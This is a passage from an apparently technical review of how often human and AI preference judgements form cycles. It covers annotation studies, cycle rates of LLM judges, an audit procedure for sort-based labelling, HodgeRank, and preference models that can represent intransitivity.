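These figures are not base rates for people comparing chatbot answers or robot clips. Most of the lotteries were designed to provoke cycles, and people chose quickly, taking 1.5 to 2 seconds on average in the two response-time datasets. How often people cycle also depends on what they are comparing. In the replication by Regenwetter and colleagues, the same 18 people produced about a quarter as many cyclic triads when the prizes were sandwiches and film rentals as when they were cash, perhaps because they cared more about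 which prize they won than about small differences in the odds.

Evidence from outside gambling is mixed. Tversky ran a second experiment in which people chose between hypothetical job applicants who differed in intelligence, emotional stability and social skills. This task is closer to judging text, but each person saw each pair only three times. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues list studies that report frequent violations of transitivity in choices of sound systems, flights and software packages, and weaker evidence of violations in choices of medical treatments and potential partners.

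The mechanism can apply wherever options differ in more than one way. Suppose five answers to a question range from short and basic to long and thorough, in small steps. An annotator may prefer the more thorough answer in every neighbouring pair, because a few extra lines don't bother them, and still prefer the shortest answer to the longest. If the answers arrive in order of length, a sort can rank the longest first without the annotator comparing it with the shortest.

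## How often crowdworkers' and annotators' judgements cycle

Measuring how often annotation data contains cycles requires collecting every pairwise comparison within a set of texts, images or chatbot answers. Few studies do this, and most of those pool several people's answers. The most useful count comes from judgements of search results.

### Search results

In *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, Hui and Berberich (2021) used 12 search queries with 12 documents each. About 50 crowdworkers judged which of two documents was more relevant to the query. Each of the 66 pairs per query received at least three judgements, and the study used the majority answer.

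Of the 2,640 triads, 97 were cyclic, or 3.7%. One query had none, and the worst had 21 out of 220.

Annotator error alone would produce about as many cycles. The study reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.498 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect), which implies that two workers agreed on a pair about 75% of the time. If every pair were equally hard, each worker would be wrong about 15% of the time and a majority of three about 6%. With the majority's error rate as e, the e(1−e) baseline would be 5.5%.

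That is probably too high, because some pairs were much easier than others. Experts had already graded the documents, and Hui and Berberich picked four from each of three grades. If workers choose at random between documents of the same grade and make mistakes at a constant rate between grades, that rate has to be 9% to match the 75% agreement. Error would then make 3.3% of triads cyclic, or 87 compared with the 97 observed. This model is crude, but it accounts for nearly all the cycles without intransitive preferences.

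The count describes pooled majorities, since no worker judged enough pairs for any one query to complete many triads. For individuals, Hui and Berberich cite an earlier experiment by Carterette and colleagues, in which six trained judges compared all the pairs themselves. On average, 99% of triads were transitive, and no judge fell below 98%. Misjudging one or two pairs in a hundred would produce at least as many intransitive triads. In the lottery experiments, by comparison, 11% of triads were cyclic when the prizes were cash.

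Relevance to a query is a fairly narrow criterion, though, and judgements of helpfulness or style may cycle more often because people have more qualities to trade off.

### Ties are much less transitive

Hui and Berberich also ran a version in which workers could call two documents equivalent. Workers did so in 39% of their answers, and far more triads became inconsistent:

| Majority answers in the triad | Triads | Transitive |
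|---|---|---|
| No ties | 566 | 98% |
| One tie | 1,296 | 90% |
| Two or three ties | 778 | 32% |

When the crowd judged at least two pairs in a triad to be tied, it judged all three tied only 32% of the time. In the other 530, A tied with B and B tied with C, but A and C did not tie.

LiRE relies on this inference when it places a new item in a group after a single "equal" answer. So does QUICK-SORT-JUDGE, an earlier quicksort method for search results that also accepts ties. Some of the failures must be noise, because the tie option also cut the kappa from 0.498 to 0.253, but failures caused by noise still produce wrong labels. On this evidence, ties are a bigger concern than cycles for anyone who sorts with a tie option.

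### Chatbot answers

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to counting how often people's judgements of chatbot answers cycle. The study asked 20 graduate students to compare answers to 50 questions. Each question had six answers, and two students judged each of the 15 possible pairs, seeing the answers in opposite orders. The six answers came from models of very different ability in the easy set and from a single model in the hard set.

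The study measures inconsistency in two ways. The first is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts conflicted. The second is the smallest number of the 30 judgements per question that would have to change to produce a consistent ranking, with ties allowed.

| | Conflicting pairs | Changes needed | Changes that the conflicts force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy set | 14.5% | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| Hard set | 33.2% | 6.5 | 5.0 |

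Most of the changes needed to fit the judgements into a single order come from disagreement between annotators, so the number of changes is not a good measure of cycles. If one annotator prefers A to B and another prefers B to A, at least one of those judgements has to change, even if all the others fit a single order. In the easy set, such disagreements account for nearly all the changes.

The hard set needs about 1.5 further changes per question, which errors could also explain. If all the annotators shared one order and erred independently, 33.2% conflict would imply an error rate of 21%, or 6.3 wrong judgements out of 30. Correcting those would restore the order, so error alone would require at most 6.3 changes on average. The measured average is 6.5, and pairs of uneven difficulty or intransitive ties could easily account for the difference.

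Feng and colleagues take their results as evidence that human judgement isn't strictly transitive. That is true of the pooled answers, but they provide little evidence about any one student, because different people saw the two presentations of each pair.

### Why most preference datasets can't answer the question

A cyclic triad requires three responses to the same prompt and a separate judgement on each of the three pairs. Most RLHF data doesn't include such sets of judgements. In the Chatbot Arena conversations, for example, a user sees two answers to a prompt and picks one, so the data contains no triads however many choices it includes.

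Generating more responses helps reveal cycles only if annotators also compare most of the pairs. If a project labels half the pairs at random, about one triad in eight has all three pairs labelled. If it labels a fifth, fewer than one in a hundred do. A project that collects rankings, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, covers every triad, but annotators can't record a cycle in a ranking.

Some large datasets can't contain cycles because their labels come from scores. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) assembles 1.3 million human preferences between long answers, nearly all from SHP-2, a collection of forum posts. SHP-2 counts one comment as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. Every such label follows the order of the scores, so these labels can't form a cycle, even if the readers' own preferences did.

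The obvious reason for the gap is how long comparisons take. Feng and colleagues found that annotators took 10.4 minutes per comparison on their hard set. At that speed, one person would need 2.6 hours to compare all 15 pairs among six answers to a single question. Estimating the error rate requires comparing every pair twice, which would take 5.2 hours.

Image and video studies often compare all pairs, since people can judge a picture in seconds. But each person usually judges too few pairs to reveal cycles in their own preferences. In *Video compression dataset and benchmark of learning-based video-quality metrics* (2022), crowdworkers together compared every pair of compressed versions of each source video, but each person judged only 12 pairs, including two checks with an obvious answer. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model, whose scores can't show a cycle in the pooled votes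 either.

A study of map labels used a better design. Bobák, Čmolík and Čadík (2024), in *From Top-Right to User-Right*, wanted to know where people like a place name to sit relative to its dot. Each participant compared all 28 pairs of eight positions on three different maps, which completes every triad within one person. To measure consistency they used Kendall's coefficient:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max

Here T is the number of cyclic triads, and T_max is the most that could occur. Eight options contain 56 triads, of which at most 20 can be cyclic. Someone with two cyclic triads scores 0.9, while someone who chooses by coin toss averages 14 cyclic triads, which gives a score of 0.3.

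A careful participant whose preferences really cycle would get a low consistency score, but researchers commonly read a low score as a sign that the participant was careless or incompetent, or that the options were too alike. A project that excludes people for low scores therefore excludes the best evidence of intransitive preferences.

Researchers could also count pooled cycles in two public datasets, Hui and Berberich's own and the human part of MT-Bench. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) describes the MT-Bench data as 80 questions with answers from six models and 1,689 human judgements of the first turn. That is about 1.4 judgements per possible pair, so many triads should be complete, but there are too few repeats to estimate error well.

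### Unstable scores are not cycles

Repeated ratings are easier to find than complete triads, and they show that annotators can be inconsistent. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied two datasets with scores from 0 to 100: PRISM, where people rate chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, where they rate how harmful a prompt is. When one annotator had rated two very similar items, the researchers called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points.

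| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs rated by the same person | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent | 20% | 36% |
| Inconsistent, for the median annotator | 56% | 37% |

(The two PRISM percentages can both be right only if a few people who rated many similar pairs were unusually consistent.)

In 44 of the PRISM cases, the same person rated an identical prompt and response more than once, and their scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator scored an exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, meaning answers from someone who has no real opinion but has to enter a number. In PluriHarms, they identified three pairs of prompts with the same meaning but different wording, and 17% of people's paired ratings differed by more than 30 points.

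None of this is evidence of cycles. The scores that someone gives to a set of items in one sitting can't form a cycle, because numbers always have an order. Suppose an annotator scores A, B and C at 80, 60 and 40 today, and at 40, 60 and 80 tomorrow. Their preferences are transitive on both days but unstable. By contrast, the annotator from the first section, who picks whichever response wins on two of three attributes, gives the same answers every time, and those answers cycle. Two similar prompts may also deserve different scores, so some of the inconsistencies may not be mistakes.

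The study shows that the error rate in annotation can be high, especially on questions of value. Such errors make false cycles more likely if annotators compare every pair, and wrong labels more likely if they sort the items.

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reverses the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, so the filter also changes whose opinions count, and the reversals can't be attributed to removing noise alone.

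They chose these two datasets because the more widely used ones rarely include repeat judgements of the same output by the same person. Such repeats are also needed to estimate the error baseline for cycles.

### Do cycles become certain as responses multiply?

With so little direct evidence, the case that cycles are common leans heavily on theory. Liu and colleagues prove that a panel's majority votes will almost certainly contain a cycle if there are enough responses. Their proof assumes that:

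- every annotator has a strict ranking of all the responses, with no ties and no cycles
- annotators draw their rankings independently from the same distribution
- the distribution is either uniform or a Luce model whose weights stay between two fixed limits.

For n responses and a panel of at least three, they show that

P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. In the Luce case these depend on the size of the panel and on the limits, so the theorem doesn't say how many responses it takes.

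The n responses can be divided into n/3 separate groups of three. Under these assumptions, the rankings within different groups are independent, and each group has at least some positive chance q of a majority cycle. The chance that no group has one is therefore at most (1 − q)^(n/3), which shrinks towards zero as n grows. The limits on the weights keep q from shrinking as well.

So the practical question is how large q is. For three annotators and three responses with weights a, b and c, it works out as

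q = 12(abc)² / [(a+b+c)³(a+b)(b+c)(c+a)].

If all rankings are equally likely, q is 1/18, or 5.6%. But two annotators would then agree on a pair only half the time, and real annotators agree more often. Feng and colleagues cite agreement of 63% for MT-Bench and 66% for AlpacaFarm, another collection of judgements on chatbot answers. With weights of 6.25, 2.5 and 1, average agreement is 65% and q falls to 1.4%.

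At that rate, a set of four responses, which contains four triads, has a cycle at most 6% of the time. Nine responses contain 84 triads and would have 1.2 cyclic triads on average. The theorem's conclusion that a long list contains at least one cycle therefore holds at realistic levels of agreement, but nearly all of the list's triads can still be transitive.

The result also depends on who labels which pair. Liu and colleagues assume that the same panel votes on everything, whereas crowdsourcing projects usually give different pairs to different people. With the same three weights, and with every annotator perfectly transitive and free of error, the rates are:

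| Who judges the three pairs | Cyclic triads |
|---|---|
| The same three people judge every pair | 1.4% |
| Three new people judge each pair | 7.1% |
| One new person judges each pair | 14.1% |

A common way to collect preferences is to get one label per pair from whichever annotator is available. If someone completed the triads in such a dataset and found that 14% were cyclic, this would not show that any annotator was intransitive or careless, because the labels in a triad can come from different people with different preferences.

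These cycles become rarer as the panel grows, because a population that follows the Luce model has none. With 25 people who all judge every pair, the rate in this example is well under 1%. The model even implies what *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012) calls strong stochastic transitivity: if most people prefer A to B and most prefer B to C, the majority for A over C is at least as large as the larger of the other two majorities.

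A majority cycle in the whole population requires opinions to cluster, as they do for Ann, Ben and Chloe, and high enough agreement between annotators rules one out. If everyone's preferences are transitive, each person can hold at most two of the three preferences in a cycle, so the three majorities add up to at most 200%, and each has to exceed 50%. Under those limits, the average agreement between two random annotators across the three pairs is highest when one majority is near 100% and the other two are near 50%, where it approaches (1 + ½ + ½)/3, or two thirds. If annotators agree at least two thirds of the time on a triad, their population can't have a majority cycle on it.

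The document judgements average 75% agreement, well above this limit. The chatbot figures of 63% and 66% are just below it, so they don't rule out population cycles. But random slips lower measured agreement, so agreement between people's actual preferences is probably higher.

The assumption of strict rankings is also doubtful, since crowdworkers in Hui and Berberich's study called two documents equivalent in 39% of their answers. As n grows while the limits on the weights stay fixed, more and more responses have almost the same weight. Many of the guaranteed cycles come from these near-equal responses, and it matters little which of them a reward model ranks first.

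### AI judges

AI models now supply many preference labels, and having one compare every pair costs little, so cycles in their judgements are much better documented than cycles in human judgements. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two OpenAI models as judges of answers to general instructions. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026) had four models compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. Tripathi and colleagues also report cycle rates, as do Jahan and colleagues.

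| Study | Judge | Reported as intransitive |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Tripathi and colleagues | Llama 3, 70B | 7.6% |
| | Llama 3, 8B | 10.8% |
| Gupta and Kumar, coherence of summaries | Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.8% |
| | Mistral Small 3.1 | 4.1% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| | Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% |
| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% |

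Choosing at random would make 25% of triads cyclic on average, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better than chance. GPT-4-Turbo's judgements cycled most often when the three models that wrote the answers were close in ability.

Jahan and colleagues' figures probably overstate how often judgements cycle. The researchers call a triad untestable if the first two answers don't form a chain, for instance because B beats both A and C. If they left these triads out of the total, random answers would produce cycles in 50% of the triads counted, and their three rates correspond to roughly 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triads.

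Even when few triads are cyclic, many prompts can contain a cycle. Eight summaries of a document form 56 triads, and in Gupta and Kumar's data between 33% and 67% of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and the criterion. The cycles were unevenly spread across documents, and for one document 17 of Mistral's 56 triads were cyclic. Averaging verdicts across prompts can remove cycles. When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts over all the instructions, they found no cycles among the 20 models they were ranking.

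These AI rates can't substitute for human ones. They range from under 1% to over 20% depending on the judge and the material, so there is no single rate to use. They also partly reflect a tendency to favour an answer because it is shown first or second, which Xu and colleagues identify as a major cause of intransitivity in their judges. And a single model makes all the comparisons, whereas human labels usually mix the standards of several people.

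Feng and colleagues gave AI judges the same test as their students. On the hard questions, the model Qwen3-235B contradicted itself on 33.1% of pairs when the order of the answers changed, almost exactly the rate at which pairs of students disagreed. But the model's judgements needed only 5.2 changes per question to become consistent, while the students' needed 6.5.

Some cycles in AI judgements may have the same cause as cycles in human judgements. When Feng and colleagues had an AI judge write down its criteria once per question and apply them to every pair, contradictions fell by 16% and the number of changes needed fell by 11%. This suggests that the judge had been applying different standards to different pairs. A person who does this can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The experiment tested only models, so it doesn't show whether written criteria would reduce cycles in human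 judgements.

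## How to test for cycles while collecting preferences by sorting

A sort records no cycles because it skips every comparison that could complete one. Testing for cycles therefore requires check comparisons, in which annotators judge pairs whose order the sort only inferred. An annotator may contradict the sorted order because of a slip or a change of mind rather than a cycle, and most of the effort goes into telling these cases apart.

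Psychologists have long repeated questions to separate error from preference, but three other parts of the procedure below rest only on statistical reasoning: grouping check comparisons by rank distance, tracing chains of answers, and the re-sorting test. No published study seems to have tried these three on a sorting protocol, so it would be wise to run a small pilot first.

### The procedure

1. Give each list to a single annotator. Ann, Ben and Chloe each had a sensible ranking, but a list built from all three people's answers would still fail its checks. People also read the criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Repeating questions can't reveal this, because each of them answers consistently.
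2. Log whether each label was asked or inferred, along with the time, the order in which items arrived and which item appeared first on screen. Keep the raw answers. The curation pipeline for Skywork-Reward-V2, as Liu and colleagues describe it, corrects or down-weights labels whose cycles contradict a trusted reward model, so an audit has to come before any such step.
3. Repeat some of the asked pairs to estimate the error rate e from the reversal rate, 2e(1−e). Include pairs that are far apart in the list as well as neighbours, because errors are usually rarer on distant pairs. Repeat some pairs within a session and others in a later one. More reversals across sessions than within them suggest that preferences have drifted.
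4. Ask check comparisons at several rank distances, mixed in with ordinary questions, and don't show the annotator the finished list. In Butler and Pogrebna's lottery experiment, people ranked the three lotteries between two rounds of questions. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, warns that this may have affected their preferences. If the protocol allows ties, also check pairs from within the same tied group.
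5. When a check contradicts the list, ask it again, together with the direct answers that led the program to infer the label.
6. Re-sort a subset. The first 20 items to arrive are convenient, because the program sorted them among themselves before the others came. Sort them again in the same order of arrival, then in reverse order, at about 62 questions each.

The same-order sort in the last step is a control. An annotator with cyclic preferences who makes no errors will reproduce the original list when the items arrive in the same order, but may produce a different one when they arrive in reverse. An annotator with transitive preferences who makes errors will produce some differences both times. If the reversed sort differs from the original much more than the same-order sort does, that suggests cycles. The test is poor at detecting isolated cycles, because someone who prefers the worst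 item to the best but is otherwise consistent will usually give the same list every time.

### Reading the contradictions

If preferences are transitive, disagreement with the list should fall as rank distance grows, because distant items are easier to tell apart. Suppose an annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model, with neighbouring items 0.2 apart in reward. They will contradict a correct list on 40% of pairs two places apart, 27% at five places, 12% at ten and 2% at twenty. Slips such as pressing the wrong button keep these rates from falling all the way to zero.

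When preferences are cyclic, an annotator's disagreement with the sorted list need not fall as the items get further apart. For example, someone who follows Tversky's rule for the five lotteries contradicts the list only on distant pairs. Disagreement that stays level or rises with distance may therefore indicate a cycle. A cycle among closely ranked items is harder to spot because it looks like ordinary indecision until the annotator answers the same questions again.

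Counting contradictions by item also helps. *Intransivity on paired-comparisons instruments*, which used questionnaires covering all 190 pairs of 20 items, examined whether specific items were responsible for intransitivity. When contradictions in a sorted list cluster around one item, the reason is often just that the item is in the wrong place.

In the earlier case, the best of 100 items arrives last, loses its first comparison by mistake and lands in 51st place. The annotator will contradict the list on every check between this item and the fifty above it, some of them 50 places away, and will usually give the same answer when asked again. So even a repeated contradiction between items far apart in the list doesn't establish a cycle. The mistake is in one of the annotator's direct answers, and repeating that comparison will usually expose it.

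Suppose the program inferred A over C because the annotator preferred A to P and P to C, but in the check they choose C. Repeating all three questions will most likely give these results:

| Explanation | A or P? | P or C? | A or C? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip on the check | A | P | A |
| Early slip that misplaced A | P | P | C |
| Real cycle | A | P | C |

With a 10% error rate, someone with a real cycle repeats all three answers 73% of the time (0.9³), while someone whose first cycle came from a single mistake does so 8% of the time (0.9² × 0.1). A full repeat is therefore 9 times as likely if the cycle is real. For an error rate e, the ratio is (1−e)/e, and it is the same for longer chains. On near-ties, where the error rate might be 40%, the ratio is only 1.5. *Voting with the Graph* criticises repeated sampling for treating each comparison in isolation. Repeating the whole chain avoids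 that problem, but an annotator may still remember earlier answers or misread a response the same way each time.

In Birnbaum's reanalysis of the choices between lotteries X, Y and Z described earlier, 59 of 100 people chose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z in the first round. Only 26 of those 59 gave the same answers in the second round, and 8 reversed all three. Birnbaum's true-and-error model, which allows for response errors, estimated that 51% of people had this cyclic preference, but it fitted the data for these three lotteries poorly.

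### A worked audit

For 100 items without ties, binary insertion takes about 530 questions on average, and no sorting method can average fewer than 525. The labels for the remaining pairs, about 4,420, are inferred. Adding 200 check comparisons raises the number of questions by 38% and covers 4.5% of the inferred labels.

If the annotator contradicts 10% of a random sample of 200, the standard error is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 6% to 14%. This is the rate of disagreement, which isn't the same as the rate of wrong labels, because the annotator can also slip on the check. If the error rate on checks is e and the disagreement rate is q, the share of inferred labels that misstate the annotator's preference is

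w = (q − e) / (1 − 2e).

With q at 10% and e at 3%, w is 7.4%. With both at 10%, w is zero.

Now suppose two annotators each contradict 20 of their 200 checks, with 50 checks in each band of distance. (These figures are invented.)

| Places apart | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–5 | 13 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| 6–15 | 5 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| 16–40 | 1 of 50 | 4 of 50 |
| 41–99 | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

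The two annotators have equal totals, but a long list contains many more distant pairs than close ones. Weighting each band by the number of pairs in it gives disagreement rates of 5% for Annotator 1 and 10% for Annotator 2. Each band's sample is small, with a standard error of 4.2 points at a 10% rate, so comparing the upper two bands with the lower two is better than relying on any single row.

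Ordinary uncertainty about close calls would produce Annotator 1's pattern. Annotator 2 has ten contradictions at distances of 16 places or more, which could come from cycles or from misplaced items. Suppose Annotator 2 repeats each check and its chain, and gives all the same answers in six of the ten cases. With a 10% error rate, a contradiction caused by a single mistake would repeat in full about 8% of the time, so the chance of six or more of the ten doing so is below 1 in 10,000. That would be good evidence of cycles, as long as the six chains don't share a doubtful answer.

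With 100 repeats of asked pairs and about 60 follow-up questions, the total is 890, 68% more than the sort alone but only 18% of the 4,950 questions needed to compare every pair. The re-sorting test brings the total to just over 1,000. Sorting may save enough questions to make up for these additions. In simulations by Choi and colleagues, LiRE with 200 answers outperformed independent pairs with 1,000, though the simulated annotator's strict preferences were transitive and LiRE's different reward formula probably accounts for part of the gain.

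These numbers suit short robot clips. The sort alone would take 92 hours at the 10.4 minutes per comparison that Feng and colleagues measured for hard chatbot questions. A project with comparisons that slow should audit many short lists from the same annotator and pool the results by distance.

### Kendall and Babington Smith's count

When an annotator has compared every pair in a set, without ties, the number of cyclic triads follows from each item's number of wins:

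T = n(n−1)(n−2)/6 − Σ aᵢ(aᵢ−1)/2

Here n is the number of items and aᵢ is the number of wins for item i. The first term counts all triads. The second counts the transitive triads, because each has exactly one item that beats the other two. The difference is the number of cyclic triads. Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published the method in 1940. The coefficient ζ from the map-label study uses the maximum of T, which is n(n²−1)/24 for odd n and n(n²−4)/24 for even n.

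Their paper reports the choices a dog made between six foods, and software documentation from the University of Tübingen reproduces the data. Meat and chocolate each won four comparisons, biscuit, pear and cheese two each, and apple one. The six foods form 20 triads. Given these wins, 6 + 6 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = 15 of the triads are transitive, so T is 5. The maximum is 8, which makes ζ 0.375. Choosing by coin toss would also give a T of 5 on average.

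Four of the five cycles include the dog's choice of apple over meat, which the total doesn't show. If that one answer were reversed, T would be 1 and ζ would be 0.875. The tester should offer the dog apple and meat again before concluding that it is erratic or intransitive.

A sort would have missed all five cycles. If the foods arrive in the order meat, biscuit, chocolate, apple, pear, cheese, LiRE's procedure uses nine questions and ranks them meat, chocolate, cheese, biscuit, pear, apple. Two of the six inferred labels are wrong. One puts cheese over pear, which are two places apart, and the other puts meat over apple, which are at opposite ends of the list. Comparing the top item with the bottom one would have caught the second error, which is the more consequential.

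The formula works only when people have actually compared every pair, because filling gaps with inferred labels adds triads that are transitive by construction. Ties also require a different count. *Inconsistency in the ordinal pairwise comparisons method with and without ties (2017)* shows that allowing ties raises the maximum number of inconsistent triads among four items from 2 to 4.

### HodgeRank

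HodgeRank, which Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, can use incomplete data and answers of different strengths. For each pair, let Y(i,j) be the share of answers favouring i minus the share favouring j, and let w(i,j) be the number of answers. The method finds the scores s that minimise

Σ w(i,j) × [s(i) − s(j) − Y(i,j)]².

The score differences are the ranking part of the data, and the remainder is the cyclic part. The two parts are orthogonal, so their weighted sums of squares add up to the total for the data. The cyclic part's share of that total measures how poorly a single ranking describes the answers.

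Suppose an annotator answers each of three questions 20 times:

| Pair | Chosen | Y | Ranking part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 90% | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| B over C | 75% | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C over A | 60% | 0.2 | −0.3 | 0.5 |

The sum of Y around the circle, which Jiang and colleagues call the curl, is 1.5, and each pair's cyclic part is a third of that, or 0.5. The squared ranking parts sum to 0.18 and the squared cyclic parts to 0.75, so 81% of the total is cyclic.

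A cyclic part above zero doesn't necessarily mean that preferences cycle. If the annotator instead chose A over C 90% of the time, the preferences would be transitive, but 5% of the total would still be cyclic because 0.8 and 0.5 don't add up to 0.8. The effect is much larger with a single answer per pair. Every Y is then 1 or −1, and a transitive set of n items has a cyclic share of (n−2)/(3n), which is 11% for three items and 33% for 100. When every pair has exactly one answer, n and T also determine the cyclic share, so HodgeRank adds no information beyond the count. It is more useful when some pairs are missing or have several answers.

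HodgeRank can also show where the conflict lies. Jiang and colleagues imagine gourmets who can't agree on an order for hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or for caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. Most of the conflict would then be local, within triads, and the ranking would still be reliable for items far apart in it. When some pairs haven't been compared, the method also separates conflict that appears only in longer loops. This helps in an audited sort because a check comparison may complete a loop of five or six items without completing any triad.

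HodgeRank can't detect cycles in a sort that has no checks. In *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, Singh and Davidov (2026) prove that the leftover part is always zero when the compared pairs form a tree (a network without loops). SeqRank's questions always form a tree because each one introduces a new segment.

Singh and Davidov also developed formal tests for the cyclic part. In a simulation with 30 items, 10 answers per pair and two overlapping cyclic triads, Kendall and Babington Smith's count detected the cycles 8% of the time and the new test 82%. The count did badly because it uses only the majority winner of each pair, while the simulated answers also measured how strongly one item was preferred. A version of the count that used those strengths reached 50%.

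### Evidence that preferences are transitive

Cycles may exist even if the checks find none. If all 200 checks agree with the list, the disagreement rate is probably below 1.5%, but up to about 66 labels could still be wrong.

Most tests assume that preferences are transitive and look for evidence against this, so with too little data they usually don't reject transitivity. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) instead presents a test that assumes weak stochastic transitivity fails and concludes that it holds only if the data are strong enough to rule out a violation.

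For three items with n answers per pair, even an annotator who always gives the same transitive answers produces a test statistic of 2n ln 2, or 1.39n. The 5% threshold is 4.23, so the test needs at least four answers on every pair to confirm transitivity. If the annotator picks the better item only 60% of the time, it needs about 105 per pair. Toyoda's simulations used 100 to 900 answers per pair, and the test doesn't yet cover designs that leave some pairs out. An annotation project can put an upper bound on how many inferred labels are wrong, but it can rarely collect the answers this test needs to confirm transitivity.

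Tests of the Bradley–Terry model, such as the one in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model (2024)*, can't establish that preferences are cyclic, because transitive preferences can also fail them. Measures of how consistent a sorted dataset looks aren't reliable evidence either. Researchers who grade essays by pairwise comparison have found that choosing each pair based on earlier answers can inflate the apparent reliability of the resulting scale, a problem Vitello and Bramley (2017) examined in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*.

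### Which design to use

The table compares ways of using about 900 answers from one annotator on a pool of 100 items, which contains 161,700 triads. Sorting alone needs fewer answers.

| Design | Answers | Triads with all three pairs asked | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting alone | 530 | Some, but never a cyclic one | Nothing about cycles |
| Sorting with checks and repeats | 890 | Includes those that the checks complete | Wrong inferred labels by distance, and individual cycles |
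| Random pairs, asked once | 900 | About 970 | Cyclic triads, but not whether error caused them |
| Random pairs, asked twice | 900 | About 120 | Cyclic triads and the error rate |
| All pairs in 30 sets of six, asked twice | 900 | 600 | Cyclic triads and the error rate, with more data |

The random pairs must come from a fixed pool, because if every comparison uses two new items, as in the baseline for SeqRank, no three items are ever all compared with one another. Even with a fixed pool, Singh and Davidov show that asking about each pair only once makes it impossible to distinguish cycles from errors without a further assumption, such as knowing which few items are suspect. When the suspect items were known, their tests on sparse random designs detected planted cycles 42–55% of the time with half the pairs answered, and 31–43% of the time with a third answered.

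Sets of six are best for estimating how common cycles are, because every question contributes to several complete triads. If the sets are drawn at random from the pool, the rate of cyclic triads within them is an unbiased estimate of the rate across the pool. But they don't rank all 100 items, and they show only a small sample of the cycles. Sorting with checks gives the full ranking and shows which parts of it to distrust. However, the checks don't complete a random sample of triads, so the cycle rate among those triads shouldn't be reported as the annotator's overall rate.

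For four to six responses per prompt, comparing every pair takes little more work than sorting and makes the inferred labels unnecessary. For long lists, it is sensible to start with a pilot using sets of six, with the same annotators and kind of material. If cyclic triads are no more common than expected from the error rate, sorting with checks is a reasonable choice. If they are clearly more common, comparing random pairs is safer because it keeps the conflicting answers in the data.

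## Preference models that can represent cycles and context

Comparing random pairs keeps an annotator's conflicting answers in the data, but a Bradley–Terry model still averages them away in training. Several newer models drop the assumption that each response has one fixed score, and most of these can represent a cycle. Experiments so far give little evidence that this ability improves predictions of human preferences.

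### Reading both responses together

The most direct approach is to show the model both responses at once. Jiang, Ren and Lin (2023), in *LLM-Blender*, trained a model called PairRanker, which later papers call PairRM. It reads the prompt and two responses as one text and gives each response a score. The difference between the scores is the model's confidence that the first response is better. Since A's score can change depending on which response it is compared with, the model can predict A over B, B over C and C over A.

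Good chatbot answers often differ only slightly, and Jiang, Ren and Lin argued that a model could judge such differences better by reading the answers side by side. They didn't choose this design to represent cycles. Their training labels came from automatic metrics that score each response by how closely it matches a reference answer, so the labels from any one metric can't form a cycle.

The main drawback is the number of model runs required. Comparing N responses in both orders takes N(N−1) runs, or 9,900 for 100 responses, while a scalar reward model needs 100. Both orders are necessary because swapping the responses can change the result. Jiang, Ren and Lin shuffled the order during training to reduce this effect, but Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) say in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* that the outputs of such models remain highly asymmetric.

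*LLM-Blender* also offers a shortcut that picks a winner in N−1 comparisons. The program keeps the best response so far and compares it with each new one, much as SeqRank's root comparison does. This always finds a Condorcet winner if the model's pairwise results contain one. In a cyclic triad, however, the response compared last always wins. If A beats B and C comes last, C beats A, and the program never compares C with B. A model that can represent cycles is therefore of little use if the program that picks the winner works like a sort. Adding up each response's confidence scores over all comparisons avoids this problem and also performed best in the *LLM-Blender* experiments.

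### The General Preference Model

A general preference model predicts which of two responses people will prefer without giving each a single score. Zhang and colleagues proposed one, which they named the General Preference Model, that needs only one run per response. It gives each response a vector, a short list of numbers, and computes the preference from the two vectors. In two dimensions, with A = (a₁, a₂) and B = (b₁, b₂), the formula is:

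score(A over B) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

The σ function from the Bradley–Terry model turns this score into a probability. Swapping A and B reverses the score's sign, which is what "skew-symmetric" means, so the order of presentation can't affect which response the model prefers. With more dimensions, the model takes the numbers two at a time, applies the formula to each pair and adds the results.

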